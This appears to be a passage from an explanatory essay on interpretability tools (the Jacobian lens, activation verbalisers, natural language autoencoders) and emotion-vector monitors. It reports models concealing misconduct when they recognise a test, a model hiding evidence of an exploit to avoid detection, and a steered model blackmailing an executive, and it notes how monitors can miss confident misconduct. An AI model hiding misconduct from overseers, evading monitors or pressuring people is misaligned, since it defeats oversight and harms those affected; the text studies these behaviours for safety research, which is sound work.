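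### Reading an activation without choosing a concept first

An emotion vector can only test for the emotion that the researcher chose in advance. Other methods start with an activation and produce a description of it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces one called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation tends to make a model say, immediately or later.

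To build the lens for a layer, researchers measure how a tiny change to the activation at one token changes the final-layer activations at that token and all later ones. For a given text, a table of numbers called a Jacobian describes these effects. Averaging it over positions and 1,000 prompts gives a single matrix J for the layer. The reading for an activation h is then

lens(h) = softmax( W norm(Jh) )

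where "norm" rescales the vector, W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn final activations into scores for each token, and "softmax" converts the scores to probabilities. The result is a ranking of the model's whole vocabulary.

The matrix J corrects for the different ways layers may store the same information. Suppose that, in the final layer, the first entry of an activation promotes the word "bug" and the second promotes "fine". If the layers in between swap the entries, an activation of (1, 2) at an earlier layer becomes (2, 1) at the final layer. An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to (1, 2) and would wrongly favour "fine". The Jacobian lens includes the swap and favours "bug".

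Averaging over many contexts also distinguishes the lens from a prediction of the next word. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and introspect, the lens listed "halfway" and "done" as it counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In safety tests, the lens listed words such as "leverage" and "panic". It sometimes also listed "fake" or "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised it was being tested. When researchers removed the directions for that recognition, the model could show misconduct that it otherwise concealed. This is evidence that the model used those directions, and researchers did not have to train a detector for fake scenarios in advance.

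The lens avoids some of the problems with labelled data, but its readings are ambiguous in another way. It identifies an activation by its typical effects, whereas a probe uses its typical causes. A state that makes a model likely to say "panic" might concern the model's own character, a user, or somebody in a story. If both "panic" and "leverage" appear, we still can't tell whether the model represents emotions or situations. The lens is also limited to labels in the model's vocabulary, so it can't directly name a concept that takes more than one token. In roughly the first third of the layers, its readings are mostly uninterpretable. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the lens as an approximate and incomplete tool.

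Activation verbalisers describe an activation in ordinary sentences, which removes the limit on length. Peiris recounts that Anthropic's verbaliser described "escalating excitement" while Mythos Preview was building one of its exploits, and "cleanup to avoid detection" once it began to hide the evidence. Such descriptions are much easier to understand than a list of tokens, but they are also too easy to believe, because a language model can write a fluent explanation of almost anything.

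Natural language autoencoders add a check in which one model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain much of the same information. But the two models might learn to use words in the same unusual ways, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description is true when its words are read in their ordinary sense. SAEs can also reconstruct activations well from the wrong directions. A researcher could test a description by changing one claim in it, rebuilding the activation, and checking whether the original model's behaviour changes to match the new claim.

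### When a reliable response is enough

People who run a model may not need to know exactly what a vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using emotion vectors as monitors, so that a strong response from "desperate" or "angry" would trigger extra checks or human review. If the "desperate" vector actually tracks a shortage of options, the monitor might work just as well, or even better if a shortage of options is what leads models to cheat. Low error rates likewise matter more than a theory of content for the probes that Google uses to detect cyberattacks.

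This practical reading of the detector-response criterion suits most uses of detectors. A company can measure a monitor's hits and false alarms without deciding between Peiris's hypothesis and Anthropic's.

What a vector represents still matters when a monitor is used on cases unlike those in the test, because different hypotheses about this predict different failures. For example, the "angry" vector responded when Claude refused to help design features that would exploit children, so a monitor that treated anger as a warning sign would flag good behaviour. A monitor for "desperate" that read every token would also respond to users in trouble, so it should probably read only the tokens that the model writes.

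A detector's misses are harder to anticipate. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model away from nervousness, it blackmailed the executive more often and reasoned confidently, with few moral doubts. A monitor for desperation could easily miss such confident misconduct, even if it reliably detects misconduct that involves desperation.
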